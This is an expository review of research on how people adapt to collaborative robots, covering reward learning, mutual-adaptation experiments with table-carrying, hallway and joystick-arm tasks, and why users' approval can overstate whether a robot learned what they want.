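# Human adaptation to robots and its effect on measured endorsement

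## Using a person's approval to check what a robot has learned

Human adaptation to a robot is any change in a person's strategy, expectations, skill or preferences that comes from working with the robot. Some robots learn what a person wants by observing that person, and engineers usually check whether such a robot learned correctly by asking the person whether they like what it does. If the person has adapted in the meantime, their approval may be due as much to that adaptation as to the robot's learning.

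### Reward functions and how a robot infers one

Take a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table at home. Its designers could script every motion, but the script would fail as soon as someone moved a chair. So they give the robot a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is, and the robot acts to make the total high. For the coffee, the number might rise while the cup stays upright and fall as the arm comes near a laptop. Most current work writes this as a weighted sum,

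R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₖφₖ(τ),

where τ is a trajectory (the arm's whole path from start to finish), each φ is a feature such as tilt or distance to the laptop, and each weight θ states how much that feature counts.

The weights are hard to specify because few people could say how many centimetres of clearance around the laptop are worth one degree of tilt. People also disagree. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who wants an item as quickly as possible and another who prefers a cautious handover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from how they act. The person guides the arm across the table a few times, and an algorithm searches for weights under which those paths would have been sensible choices. The result is the learned reward, the robot's estimate of what the person wants. Other methods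 start from corrections, or from the person's choices between pairs of trajectories.

Demonstrations leave gaps in that estimate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright while the arm passes the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the person does not care about the laptop, or perhaps they do and had no attention to spare. Their model gives each feature an attention term β as well as a weight:

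P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)).

Attention and weight affect the demonstrations only through their product. When that product is near zero for the laptop, the demonstrations fit an indifferent owner and a distracted one equally well, and more demonstrations given in the same distracted way would not distinguish the two.

Outside a simulator, an engineer who suspects such an error usually can't compare the learned reward with the true one, because the true one isn't available. Dennler and colleagues treat a user's reward function as something that nobody can observe directly, only infer through interaction. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, concede in a footnote that their field has no well-defined way to evaluate a reward.

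### From approval to a verdict on the reward

Endorsement is a person's approval of a robot's behaviour, as researchers measure it through ratings, choices or continued use.

A rating scores one behaviour or statement, and its meaning depends heavily on the question asked. In *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for household robots that adapt to individuals, 15 people used a 10-point scale to rate how plausible a set of preferences was and how human-like the matching demonstrations looked. Preferences drawn from user profiles scored 7.73 for plausibility and 9.93 for human-likeness. These scores are high, but the raters were judging whether somebody might have such preferences, not whether they shared them.

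Pairwise choice requires less of evaluators than scoring does. Evaluators in *RobotArena ∞* (2025) watch two videos of robots attempting the same task from the same starting point, without knowing which system produced which. They then pick the better one or declare a tie, and explain why in writing. This avoids the problem that one person's 7 is another person's 5, but it loses information. Kharyal and colleagues point out that someone who sees two bad attempts can call them equal but cannot say that both are bad.

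Continued use is the most natural measure of approval, but also the slowest. It shows whether people keep using the robot after the novelty wears off or switch it off and do the task themselves. This takes weeks to find out, and most studies last an hour or two.

Whichever measure they use, researchers tend to infer from a person's approval that the robot learned the reward correctly. The strength of this inference depends on how often people approve of a robot that learned the wrong reward. If people approve nine times in ten when the learned reward is right and three times in ten when it is wrong, approval triples the odds that the reward is right. Now suppose that after two weeks with the robot, people have got used to it, and the second figure rises to six in ten. The same rating then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, although the robot has not changed.

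Approval can also understate what a robot has learned. Some algorithms choose which trajectories to show a user so as to learn as much as possible from each answer. Dennler and colleagues explain that as such an algorithm's estimate gets closer to the user's true preference, the options it shows tend to score near zero under that preference, because it is still unsure how to rank such options. The user sees mediocre behaviour and no progress even though the estimate is improving.

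### How reward-learning studies test themselves

Much of the field avoids the difficulty by using simulated people. A programmer writes a reward function, a simulated person answers queries according to it, and the researchers measure how well the algorithm recovers the function. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) says that most robotics research on learning from human preferences works this way because real labels are expensive; an early large study on Atari video games needed more than 5,500 labels for each trained policy.

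Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Of the studies that did, 41% included non-experts. The margin is thin, since they list 22 of the 45 as having outside participants, and one citation appears in both groups. They also left out work on large language models and papers that had appeared only as preprints. A generous recount might reach half, which would still be low for a field that studies what people want. Where they list the number of participants, it ranges from 4 to 143.

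A study can use human raters without checking whether the finished robot does what they want. Kharyal and colleagues repeat the survey's finding and call the gap alarming. In their own study, eight participants rated clips of simulated robots, using anywhere from 4 to 12 rating levels and often giving different ratings to clips that the simulator scored almost alike. The researchers then trained robots on those ratings and graded them by the simulator's own reward. This is a fair test of whether human ratings can be used to recover a known goal, but the grade does not include the raters' opinion of the finished robot.

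In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between pairs of clips, with the simulator's score shown above each clip as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower score, because a high-scoring motion can look clumsy. Since people can disagree with the simulator's "true" reward even when they can see it, a good match to that reward is weak evidence that a person would be satisfied.

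Several 2026 studies instead tell participants what to want. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested *CRED*, a method that generates new scenes so that it can ask more informative questions, with 25 people on two tasks. Participants were told to keep a robot carrying a cup over a table away from electronics, and to keep a delivery robot off asphalt roads. The researchers turned these instructions into exact weights, which for the tabletop task were −2.0 for passing over electronics, −0.1 each for fruit and accessories, and −1.0 for path length. After six choices per task, the reward that CRED inferred had a median correlation with the weights of 0.97 on the tabletop task and 0.78 on the delivery task, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for the better of two rival methods.

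Such a design gives researchers a standard for judging the robot, which makes it a sensible choice for comparing algorithms, but it leaves out what participants themselves want. Someone who would accept a longer detour than the −1.0 implies can follow the instruction exactly and still disagree with the "ground truth". When a few results in the tabletop task fell far from the rest, Tung and colleagues suggested that those participants may not have followed instructions. They may be right, but in a study of this kind any change of mind, or any wish the experimenters did not supply, will show up as an error by the person.

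The two studies by Merker, Walker and Bobu use the coffee task and the same device. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 participants heard all four objectives (mug upright, low over the table, away from the laptop, away from people) in advance and again before each condition. They then gave corrective demonstrations after one of three prompts: a bare request, a display of the robot's current behaviour, or a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. On average, the learned reward improved only after the prompt naming the feature and got slightly worse after the other two. Part of that gain came from how the algorithm weighted the new demonstrations, and when the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Five participants preferred the prompt naming the feature, five the display of behaviour and two the bare request.

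The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced demonstrations with choices between pairs of trajectories. Another 12 people learned the objectives, watched three trajectories that scored well under the researchers' weights, and answered ten queries on each of two tasks. Explanations and a better starting estimate each improved recovery of the reward by a wide margin (p < 0.001). Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231), and the condition with the better starting estimate but no explanation had the worst average rank.

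Twelve people are too few to show that no difference exists, and they ranked ways of being questioned rather than the resulting robots. Still, the researchers knew the right answer in these two experiments, and participants' preferences were a poor guide to which method had found it.

All of these sessions were short. The algorithm combines a person's answers by multiplying the probability of each answer given one set of weights, which assumes that what the person wants stays the same from the first answer to the last. That assumption is harmless over ten queries in a laboratory, with the objectives freshly stated, but it is a substantial one for a robot that keeps learning in someone's kitchen for months.

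### What can change in the person

Four things can change while a person works with a robot, and each can raise a later rating even if what the robot learned has not improved. Most of the examples use the coffee robot, whose learned reward ignores the laptop.

The person's *strategy* is how they go about the joint task. An owner who has twice seen the robot carry the cup over the keyboard starts closing the laptop and moving it aside before calling the robot. The deliveries now go well, but the robot's reward is as wrong as before.

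*Expectations* are what the person thinks the robot will do and what they count as good for a robot. After a week of watching the arm swing wide at the corner of the table, the owner stops bracing for a spill and scores the same motion higher. Kharyal and colleagues build a similar change into their method by letting the rating categories change as the robot improves. They borrow the term "response shift" from research on fatigue and quality of life, where it means people adjusting their internal standards over time.

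*Skill* is what the person can do. Taking a full cup from a moving gripper is awkward at first but easy after thirty tries, so the handover feels smoother even though the arm moves the same way as before.

*Preferences* are what the person wants, as distinct from what they know or can do. Tung and colleagues mention users who would accept less tidy folding to get the laundry done faster. One such user might begin by wanting neat folds, put up with a quick and sloppy robot, and some months later no longer mind which they get, even when offered neat folding at the same speed. This preference shift is the awkward case, because a learned reward that was wrong at first has become right now that the person's preference has changed to match it. In the laptop example, the learned reward stays wrong and the owner has compensated for it. A satisfaction score taken at the end looks the same in both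 cases, so telling them apart takes an experiment designed for the purpose.

### What studies of co-adaptation measure

A separate line of research looks directly at how people and machines adjust to each other. Researchers call this co-adaptation, co-learning or mutual adaptation, often using the terms interchangeably. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews the peer-reviewed literature published before January 2024 and tabulates 77 studies, on subjects ranging from restaurant-waiter simulations to prosthetic control.

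These studies mostly reported benefits to the team. Of the 77, 32 reported improvements in performance, 29 in decision-making, 18 in trust and 13 in people's mental models, meaning their working picture of how the partner behaves. As formal measures of teamwork, 24 studies used effectiveness, 15 efficiency and 10 accuracy. Kumar and colleagues complain that they could not tell whether "accuracy" referred to finishing the task, some particular parameter or the algorithm. Their tables include almost nothing about whether a machine had correctly worked out what its partner wanted. The closest example is a 2014 experiment with a dish-shaped robot on a dining table and 42 participants, whose listed measures include how accurately the robot adapted to individual preferences.

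The evidence is also limited. Of the 77 studies, 23 had no participants, some of them because they were conceptual papers, and another 15 had fewer than ten. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories. Kumar and colleagues call for research on sustained, long-term use, where adaptation would probably show most.

Another limit of most experiments on mutual adaptation is that the designers give the robot its goal in advance. In the table-carrying experiments of Nikolaidis and colleagues, for instance, the robot starts with the information that one way of turning the table is better, and it has to estimate how readily its human partner will switch to it. Such experiments are good evidence about how people change, how quickly, and how the change affects their trust in the robot, but they do not test a learned reward. Applying their results to a robot that learned its reward is an inference,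 though it seems a reasonable one, since the person carrying the table with the robot cannot see where its goal came from.

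## How people switch to the robot's strategy

Someone carrying a table with a robot sees which way the robot is turning it and has to decide whether to turn the same way. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, modeled that decision, had a robot plan with the model, and measured how many people changed direction and how they rated the robot afterwards. They also asked each person beforehand which way they wanted to turn the table, so a change of strategy is directly visible in their data.

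The robot is HERB, a mobile household robot with an arm. It and its partner have to get a table out of a room. They can turn the table clockwise, which leaves the robot facing the door (Goal A), or counter-clockwise, which leaves it facing away from the door (Goal B). Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that Goal A is better because it gives the robot's forward-facing sensor a clear view of the exit. A newcomer doesn't know this and may well prefer Goal B.

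### Modes, memory and adaptability

In the model, each way of turning the table is a mode. The person and the robot start in different modes, and the table does not move while their modes differ. After a disagreement, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise stays in their own. Someone with α = 1 switches at the first disagreement, and someone with α = 0 never does. The model also includes a small chance that a person does something that fits neither mode, and the robot ignores such steps when it estimates α.

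Before a person can switch to the robot's mode, they have to work out what it is. Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that people look only at the last k steps and take the robot to be in the mode it followed most often in that time. The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model is named after this limit on memory, which follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people seldom have the time or mental capacity to choose perfectly. Limiting memory also keeps the computation manageable, because the number of situations the robot has to plan for grows exponentially with k.

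The robot has to estimate its partner's α. It considers five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), starts by treating them as equally likely, and updates their probabilities each time the person responds to a disagreement. If the person refuses to switch, the robot multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α, the chance that a person with that α would refuse, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the person switches, it multiplies by α instead. For a first refusal, the products are 0.2 × 1, 0.2 × 0.75, 0.2 × 0.5, 0.2 × 0.25 and 0.2 × 0, which add up to 0.5. Dividing them by 0.5 gives the second column of figures below.

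| Value of α | Start | After one refusal | After two refusals | After a refusal, then a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected chance of switching next time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

A single refusal to switch rules out α = 1, which would mean the person always switches. It also halves the expected chance that the person will switch next time. The first clash does not count as a refusal, because the person has not yet seen what the robot is doing.

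The robot chooses its actions using a planning method called a mixed-observability Markov decision process, which handles both variables the robot can observe and variables it has to infer. Here it observes the table's angle and the modes of the last three steps, and infers α. The 734 observable situations and five values of α give 3,670 states, few enough for a computer to work out a good action for each one ahead of time. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

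A simplified calculation shows how this leads the robot to hold its course at first and then give way. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up on the same task, sets the reward at 20 for the better goal and 15 for the other, and reduces any reward by a tenth for each step of delay. Suppose the person will switch next time with probability p. Giving way now is worth 15. Holding out for one more step, and then giving way if the person still refuses, is worth 0.9 × (20p + 15(1 − p)) = 13.5 + 4.5p, which is more than 15 when p is above one third. At the start p is 0.5, so the robot keeps turning clockwise. After one refusal p is 0.25, so it turns the person's way. The real planner looks further ahead, but it behaves the same way with a simulated partner whose α is 0, changing direction after two steps. A later version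 for joystick-controlled arms, in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), adds a penalty for disagreement, which makes the robot give way sooner.

The model contains no reward function for the person. A partner who becomes convinced that clockwise is better, one who never cared, and one who wants to finish and get paid all have a high α if they switch quickly. The robot's estimate of α is enough to predict what they will do next, but not to determine whether someone who switched has changed their mind about which way to turn the table.

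### Why one step of memory was too short

Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried k = 1 in an online pilot with 30 people. Most rated the robot highly for satisfaction and trust, but some were strongly dissatisfied. The dissatisfaction arose when the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same moment, which happened in 23% of the sessions.

Suppose the person starts counter-clockwise and the robot clockwise. The table sticks, the person tries counter-clockwise again, and the robot's estimate of α drops, so the robot changes to counter-clockwise. On the same step the person changes to clockwise to go along with the robot, and the table sticks again. The person then goes back to counter-clockwise. With k = 1, the program compares this choice only with the robot's previous direction, which was also counter-clockwise, and counts it as the person adopting the robot's mode. The estimate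 of α rises and the robot turns clockwise, even though the person has only returned to the direction they wanted from the start.

With k = 3, the program uses the direction that the person and the robot each took most often over three steps. The person's is counter-clockwise and the robot's is clockwise, so the program treats the person's return as a refusal and the robot gives way. All the later experiments used k = 3.

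In this pilot, low ratings did reflect a fault in the robot. People were unhappy because its estimate of them was wrong, and their complaints led the researchers to the error.

### The table-carrying experiment

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 50 cents each. After exclusions, they had data from 69 participants. Participants read about the task, chose Goal A or Goal B as their preferred way of doing it, and then clicked buttons to turn the table. If the robot turned the same way, they saw a video of the table moving. Otherwise the table didn't move, and they saw a message that they had tried to turn it in a different direction from the robot.

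Each person worked with one of three robots. The fixed robot always turned clockwise, so people could finish only by doing the same. The mutual-adaptation robot, which used the model, also began clockwise but changed direction once its estimate of α was low enough.

The third robot learned by cross-training, a method borrowed from human teams whose members swap jobs to find out what their colleagues need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, had adapted it for robots. In a first phase the person and the robot do their usual jobs, and the robot updates its estimate of what the person will do in each situation. In a second phase they swap. Whenever the person, now doing the robot's job, takes action a in situation s, the robot's reward function gains a fixed bonus for that pair:

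R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r.

The robot then recalculates its plan and returns to its own job. This is a crude way of learning a reward from demonstrations. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) also use reward functions to explain the difference between cross-training and mutual adaptation. A cross-trained robot adopts the person's reward function, while a mutual-adaptation robot keeps one that may differ from the person's and uses it to steer the person.

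All the participants had said they preferred Goal B. With the mutual-adaptation robot, 57% finished at Goal A, against 26% with the cross-trained robot. The published test statistic is consistent with 13 of 23 people against 6 of 23. The researchers report p = 0.036, but a version of the test corrected for small counts gives about 0.07, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 57% figure looks more reliable, since 60% switched when Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues tested the same robot on new people.

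Six people finished at Goal A with the cross-trained robot, which was supposed to learn that they preferred Goal B. The robot had begun by turning towards Goal A. Either it failed to learn these people's preference, or they adopted its first plan and then demonstrated that plan back to it during the swap. The table ends up in the same position either way, so the count of who finished where can't tell us which happened.

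Participants then rated statements about the robot on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the mutual-adaptation robot with the cross-trained one using a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one average could plausibly be lower than the other by more than a chosen margin, in this case half a point. The mutual-adaptation robot passed for trustworthiness, the quality of its actions and the quality of the collaboration. It also passed for satisfaction and intelligence, but not after a correction for running several tests. So the robot that had led more than half of its partners away from their stated choice was about as trusted, to within half a point, as the one that had mostly followed its partners.

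Everyone who worked with the fixed robot ended up at Goal A, but they agreed less strongly that it was trustworthy than people did with the mutual-adaptation robot (p = 0.048). The evidence for this difference is weak, and the statements about satisfaction and about working well together showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that a few minutes of clicking was too short to affect satisfaction. In an unplanned analysis, people who switched more readily tended to trust the fixed robot more (r = 0.45, p = 0.09), but trust in the mutual-adaptation robot was unrelated to how readily people switched.

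The written comments are consistent with this. A fifth of the people with the fixed robot said in some form that it was badly programmed. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues' first report of the experiment, *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, quotes one who called it "stubborn". People who had switched readily were more generous, whichever robot they had, and some excused it by wrongly supposing that it had no room to turn the other way or could not move backwards. When people explain a robot's behaviour by a limit it doesn't have, their acceptance of the behaviour is weak evidence that it suits them.

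### Preferences collected after training

The original cross-training study shows how a person's adaptation can affect a measure of what the robot learned. Nikolaidis and Shah had 36 people place screws for a robot to drill. About half trained the robot by swapping roles with it, and the others by rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the job with a real industrial robot arm. The people who had swapped roles agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy (averaging 4.05 against 3.00 on a five-point scale) and that it had done its job exactly as they preferred (4.74 against 3.12).

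The researchers also compared the robot's learned plan with what people said the robot should do. After cross-training, 96% of the robot's drilling actions matched, compared with 75% in the other group. But the researchers asked people after the training, and asked for a preference based on the training they had done with the robot. Eight of the 36 people had changed their preference by then. The 96% agreement therefore also reflects any change in people's preferences.

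The robots' adaptation must still account for most of the agreement, because Nikolaidis and Shah deliberately started each robot on a plan that clashed with its partner's stated preference, and 28 people kept their preference throughout. By the end of cross-training, the robot's uncertainty about its partner's next action differed significantly between people who had kept their preference and people who had changed it. They suggested using this measure to detect changes in a person's behaviour, but left that for later work.

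### Asking people to switch

The fixed robot could make people comply only by refusing to move. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues tested the effect of letting the robot speak as well. They compared three robots on the same table task, with 151 people recruited online. All three could still give way. One used movement alone, as before, another could also give an instruction ("Let's rotate the table clockwise"), and the last could also make a statement about itself ("I think I know the best way of doing the task").

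When the robot only moved, 60% of people switched to its strategy. When it also said it knew best, 79% switched, and when it instead gave an instruction, 100% did. An equivalence test showed that average trust ratings for the instructing robot and the silent one were within half a point of each other. The test did not show this for the robot that said it knew best, and participants' comments about it were sceptical. One wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers removed "I think" to make the claim bolder. The share who switched rose to 90%, which was not a significant increase, and some people still did not believe the claim.

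Everyone complied with both the instructing robot and the fixed robot, but only the fixed robot lost trust relative to its comparison. Comparing the two results directly is risky because they come from separate experiments with different participants. The simplest explanation is that people mind being blocked more than they mind doing things the robot's way. If so, approval depends partly on how a robot gets people to comply, and robots that get the table to the same final position can receive high or low ratings.

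### Repeating the task

Trust might grow as people work with a robot that respects their choices, and this might make them more willing to follow it. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this with 43 new people, who carried the table four times with the mutual-adaptation robot. After the second trial, the researchers reset the robot's estimate of α, so it began the third trial by turning clockwise again. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness and their own confidence before they started and after every trial.

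Each extra point of initial trust in the robot, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of switching in the first two trials by about 4.6, and each extra point of self-confidence divided them by about 5. Together, the two ratings correctly classified 74% of participants as switching or not. Participants gave both ratings after reading the instructions and before the robot had done anything, so the ratings reflect what they expected of it.

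Trust rose significantly during the first two trials among people who had not switched (p < 0.001), as did their self-confidence (p = 0.033). They had watched the robot give up its plan and follow theirs. Among those who had switched, trust started high and stayed about the same, though ratings near the top of a five-point scale have little room to rise.

The results did not support the second half of the hypothesis. In the last two trials 53% of people followed the robot's plan, up from 47% in the first two, but the difference was not significant. Everyone who had switched earlier kept following the robot's plan, and 3 of the 23 people who had held out (13%) now switched. Those who had held out trusted the robot more than before but were just as unwilling to follow it. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to confidence, since these people had finished the job by their own method and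 expected it to work again. The people who had switched could have reasoned the same way about the robot's method.

People who switched to the robot's plan had trusted the robot from the start, and that trust was part of the reason they switched. A researcher who collected ratings only at the end would find high trust in this group and might wrongly conclude that working together had won them over. Trust was also high at the end among people who had conceded nothing and whose robot ended up doing what they had asked for. A researcher therefore could not use the final ratings alone to work out whether the robot had done what a person asked.

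The experiment had no group that worked with the fixed robot four times, so the rise in trust may be partly due to familiarity or relief at finishing, as well as to the robot giving way.

### From the table to a hallway

α is supposed to describe the person, so it ought to carry over to other tasks. To check, the researchers built a second task in which the person and the robot meet in a hallway and must pass on opposite sides. They asked people which side they preferred and gave the robot a plan that required the same side. With 65 people who did only this task, 48% moved over. The robot's estimates separated the two groups sharply, with an average α of 0.85 for those who moved and 0.07 for those who did not.

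Another 58 people carried the table twice and then crossed the hallway. Of those who kept their own strategy with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway. Of those who switched to the robot's strategy with the table, only 50% switched again in the hallway. Behaviour in the first task predicted behaviour in the second (p = 0.021) but explained only about 12% of the variation. If α were a stable trait, more than half of those who switched in the first task should have switched again in the second.

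The participants' explanations suggest why the two groups differed. Many of those who held out in both tasks said that they had seen the robot back down and expected it to do so again. "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground", wrote one. People who had given way over the table had never seen the robot back down, so they had less evidence of what it would do, and they split evenly between giving way and holding out in the hallway. Of those who gave way in both tasks, 47% said that they were responding to what the robot did. Of those who gave way over the table but not in the hallway, 29% gave a reason unrelated to robots, which was that they were already on the right-hand side, where people are supposed to walk.

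These answers are difficult to model with one fixed α. If someone refuses to move because they have learned that the robot will, they are making a reasonable prediction, but the update in the table above records the refusal as a low willingness to adapt, even though the robot's own earlier concession produced it. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that people become less adaptable the more adaptable they believe the robot to be. More recent work has dropped the fixed value. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, give each person a "stubbornness" that changes over time. The robot lets the person lead when their stubbornness passes a threshold and their preferred path conflicts with the robot's.

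### What a switch does to the evidence about a reward

A switch to the robot's strategy can distort other evidence besides ratings. Suppose an engineer had recorded the last trial of the 13 people who finished at Goal A with the mutual-adaptation robot, and had given the recordings to an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Because these people turned the table clockwise, the algorithm would have inferred that they valued facing the robot towards the door, although all 13 had said beforehand that they preferred the opposite. The robot would then have been given its own plan as a preference learned from people, and those people might well have rated the result highly.

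Some of them may really have come to prefer Goal A by then, in which case the inferred reward would be right. The experiment cannot settle this, because it counted anyone who finished at Goal A after choosing Goal B as switching, and it never gave participants a free choice at the end with the robot ready to follow either way. But they had little reason to change their minds about which goal was better. Each trial stopped when the table reached either position, so they never saw the team get through the door more easily with the robot facing it.

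Researchers can easily ask people who adapted to whom when they collect ratings, but the answers may not be reliable. In the experiment in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), people played eight rounds with each of three robot policies. After each series, they chose one of four descriptions: nobody had adapted, they had, the robot had, or both had. For one policy, which responded poorly to what people did, 60% said that nobody had adapted and 40% that they themselves had needed to. For each of the other two policies, half said that both sides had adapted, 30% that only the robot had, and 20% that they had needed to adapt to the robot. People may have disagreed about the same policy because their experiences really differed, since these policies respond to what each person does, but a researcher could not tell from the answers alone who was right.

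### How far the results reach

The preferences in the table experiments were weak and partly created by the researchers, who told people that the table started with a slight counter-clockwise tilt so that Goal B would look closer. Someone who chooses a direction to save a click or two loses little by changing it. The 57% is therefore probably too high for preferences people hold for their own reasons, such as a bad shoulder or a fear of scraping the door frame. The norm of walking on the right comes closest to such a reason in these studies, and several people who had switched to the robot's strategy in the table task would not do so when it meant breaking that norm.

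The researchers also excluded everyone who had chosen Goal A at the start. That makes sense in a study of how disagreements end, but the percentages therefore describe only people who initially disagreed with the robot. In a home or a factory, some users would agree with the robot from the start, and their approval would not be evidence of adaptation. The exclusion may also have made the sample more suggestible, because it removed people who ignored the hint about the tilt and chose Goal A.

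All the table and hallway experiments took place through a web page, and evidence is mixed on how well such results carry over to real robots. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 385 people videos of a robot that needed help to get through a door, filmed from a pedestrian's point of view. The findings held when they repeated part of the study with 26 people and a real robot. According to *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), some comparisons find the same effects online and in person, differing only in size, while others find different kinds of effects. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which the differences are small and depend on the context, but also notes that video removes things such as motor noise and the feeling of having a machine beside you. An older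 psychological finding, cited in *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021), is more relevant to endorsement. It showed that attitudes people form through direct experience predict their later behaviour better than attitudes they form second-hand. A trust rating given after a few videos may therefore be a poor predictor of whether that person would keep using the robot.

The online table task removes most of what makes disagreement unpleasant, because a clash takes one click and produces a polite message. With a real table, a person would be pulling a heavy object one way while a machine pulled it the other. That might make people give way sooner, or trust the robot less when they do, but the online results do not show which.

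## Robots that give way in order to keep trust

Someone carrying a table with a robot can stop the table from turning, but someone steering a robot arm with a joystick only sends signals, and the arm does all the moving. A robot arm designed only to complete the task could therefore ignore its user completely. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis and colleagues gave such a robot a small penalty for disagreeing with its user, to represent the trust a robot loses when it overrules people.

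Shared autonomy combines a person's steering with the robot's own planning. Its main use is in assistive arms for people with limited use of their own. A robotic arm of this kind moves and rotates in six ways, but a typical joystick controls only two at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch between them. Software can take over much of this work if it can infer what the user is reaching for.

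The usual method assumes that the user has chosen the right goal. The robot estimates how likely the user is to want each object, updates these estimates from the joystick input, and moves in a way that helps with all the likely ones. In the first experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), ten people picked up objects faster with this method than with a rival method that helped only once the target was fairly certain. They still leaned towards the rival, with an average rating of 2.90 on a scale from 1 (prefer the rival) to 7 (prefer the faster method), though this result was not significant. They also felt more in control with the rival. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own" when using the faster method.

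Nikolaidis and colleagues drop the assumption that the user is right, since a user may choose an unstable grasp or stack something heavy on something fragile. In their main example, two bottles stand on a table and the user steers towards the left one, but the robot's reward function gives a higher value to the right one, perhaps because the left is too heavy.

### The price of a disagreement

In the table task, each partner could see which way the other was turning, but with the joystick neither can be sure of the other's goal. A forward movement could be aimed at either bottle, and people overshoot and correct themselves. The robot therefore jointly estimates which bottle the person is heading for and their adaptability, α.

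The model also accounts for the person's uncertainty about which bottle the robot's arm is heading for. The chance that the person switches on a given step is α times the probability they assign to the arm heading for the other bottle. For someone with α = 0.75, that chance is 0.75 if the arm moves sideways, clearly toward the other bottle, and 0.375 if it moves straight ahead and could equally be going to either.

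Reaching the robot's preferred bottle earns 11 and reaching the person's earns 10. On every step before that, the reward is

−0.32 × P(the arm is heading for the bottle the person does not want),

where P is again the person's estimate. A clear disagreement costs 0.32, an ambiguous forward step costs 0.16, and a step in clear agreement costs nothing.

If we ignore discounting and assume that the person always knows where the arm is going, the robot gains 1 point by overruling them and loses 0.32 for each step they object. After three such steps it has 10.04, barely more than the 10 it would earn by complying from the start, and after four it has 9.72. So about three steps of open disagreement cancel the advantage of the better bottle.

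The robot can also hold out for one step before giving way, as it did with the table. If the person switches with probability p, holding out is worth 11p + 10(1 − p) − 0.32, or 9.68 + p, which is more than the 10 from complying immediately when p is above 0.32. Since p again starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25 after one clear refusal, this simplified robot also holds out once and then complies.

The full planner does not always comply. In simulations with people who never switch, the average score was still above 10. Some of these simulated people began by pushing straight ahead, and by the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was so close to the robot's own bottle that finishing there scored better than turning back.

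Nikolaidis and colleagues later varied the size of the penalty over 10,000 simulated runs and described the robot's behaviour as "particularly sensitive" to it. With any penalty smaller than 0.32, the robot ignored the user and always went to its own bottle. At 0.45 and above, it nearly always went to the user's. The value they had selected earlier was at the very edge of the range in which the robot responds to the user at all.

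### The bottle experiment

The researchers recruited 51 local people to clear two bottles off a table with a real robot arm. Each person practised twice with the joystick and then said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first. The researchers made the other bottle the better goal. Everyone did the task three times with one of three robots and then answered a questionnaire on a five-point scale.

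The fixed robot always went to its own bottle. The one-way robot assumed that people never switch (α = 0) and valued both bottles equally, so it helped people reach whichever bottle they chose. The mutual-adaptation robot used the model above.

| Robot | People | Went to the bottle they had not chosen, in at least one trial | Trust | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18 | All, by design | Lower than mutual adaptation (p = 0.010) | Lower than mutual adaptation (p = 0.017) |
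| Mutual adaptation | 16 | 12 | 3.94 | 3.91 |
| One-way | 17 | 2 | Highest, but not significantly above mutual adaptation | Not significantly different from mutual adaptation |

The researchers printed exact averages only for the mutual-adaptation robot and showed the other two as bars in a chart.

In the final trial, 9 of the 16 people with the mutual-adaptation robot (56%) ended at its preferred bottle. Three others had gone there in an earlier trial and then returned to their own choice, and four never went. In total, 12 of 16 went to the robot's preferred bottle at least once in the three trials, compared with 2 of 17 under one-way adaptation. Comparing the 9 with the 2 understates the robot's influence, because the 9 covers only the last trial and the 2 covers all three.

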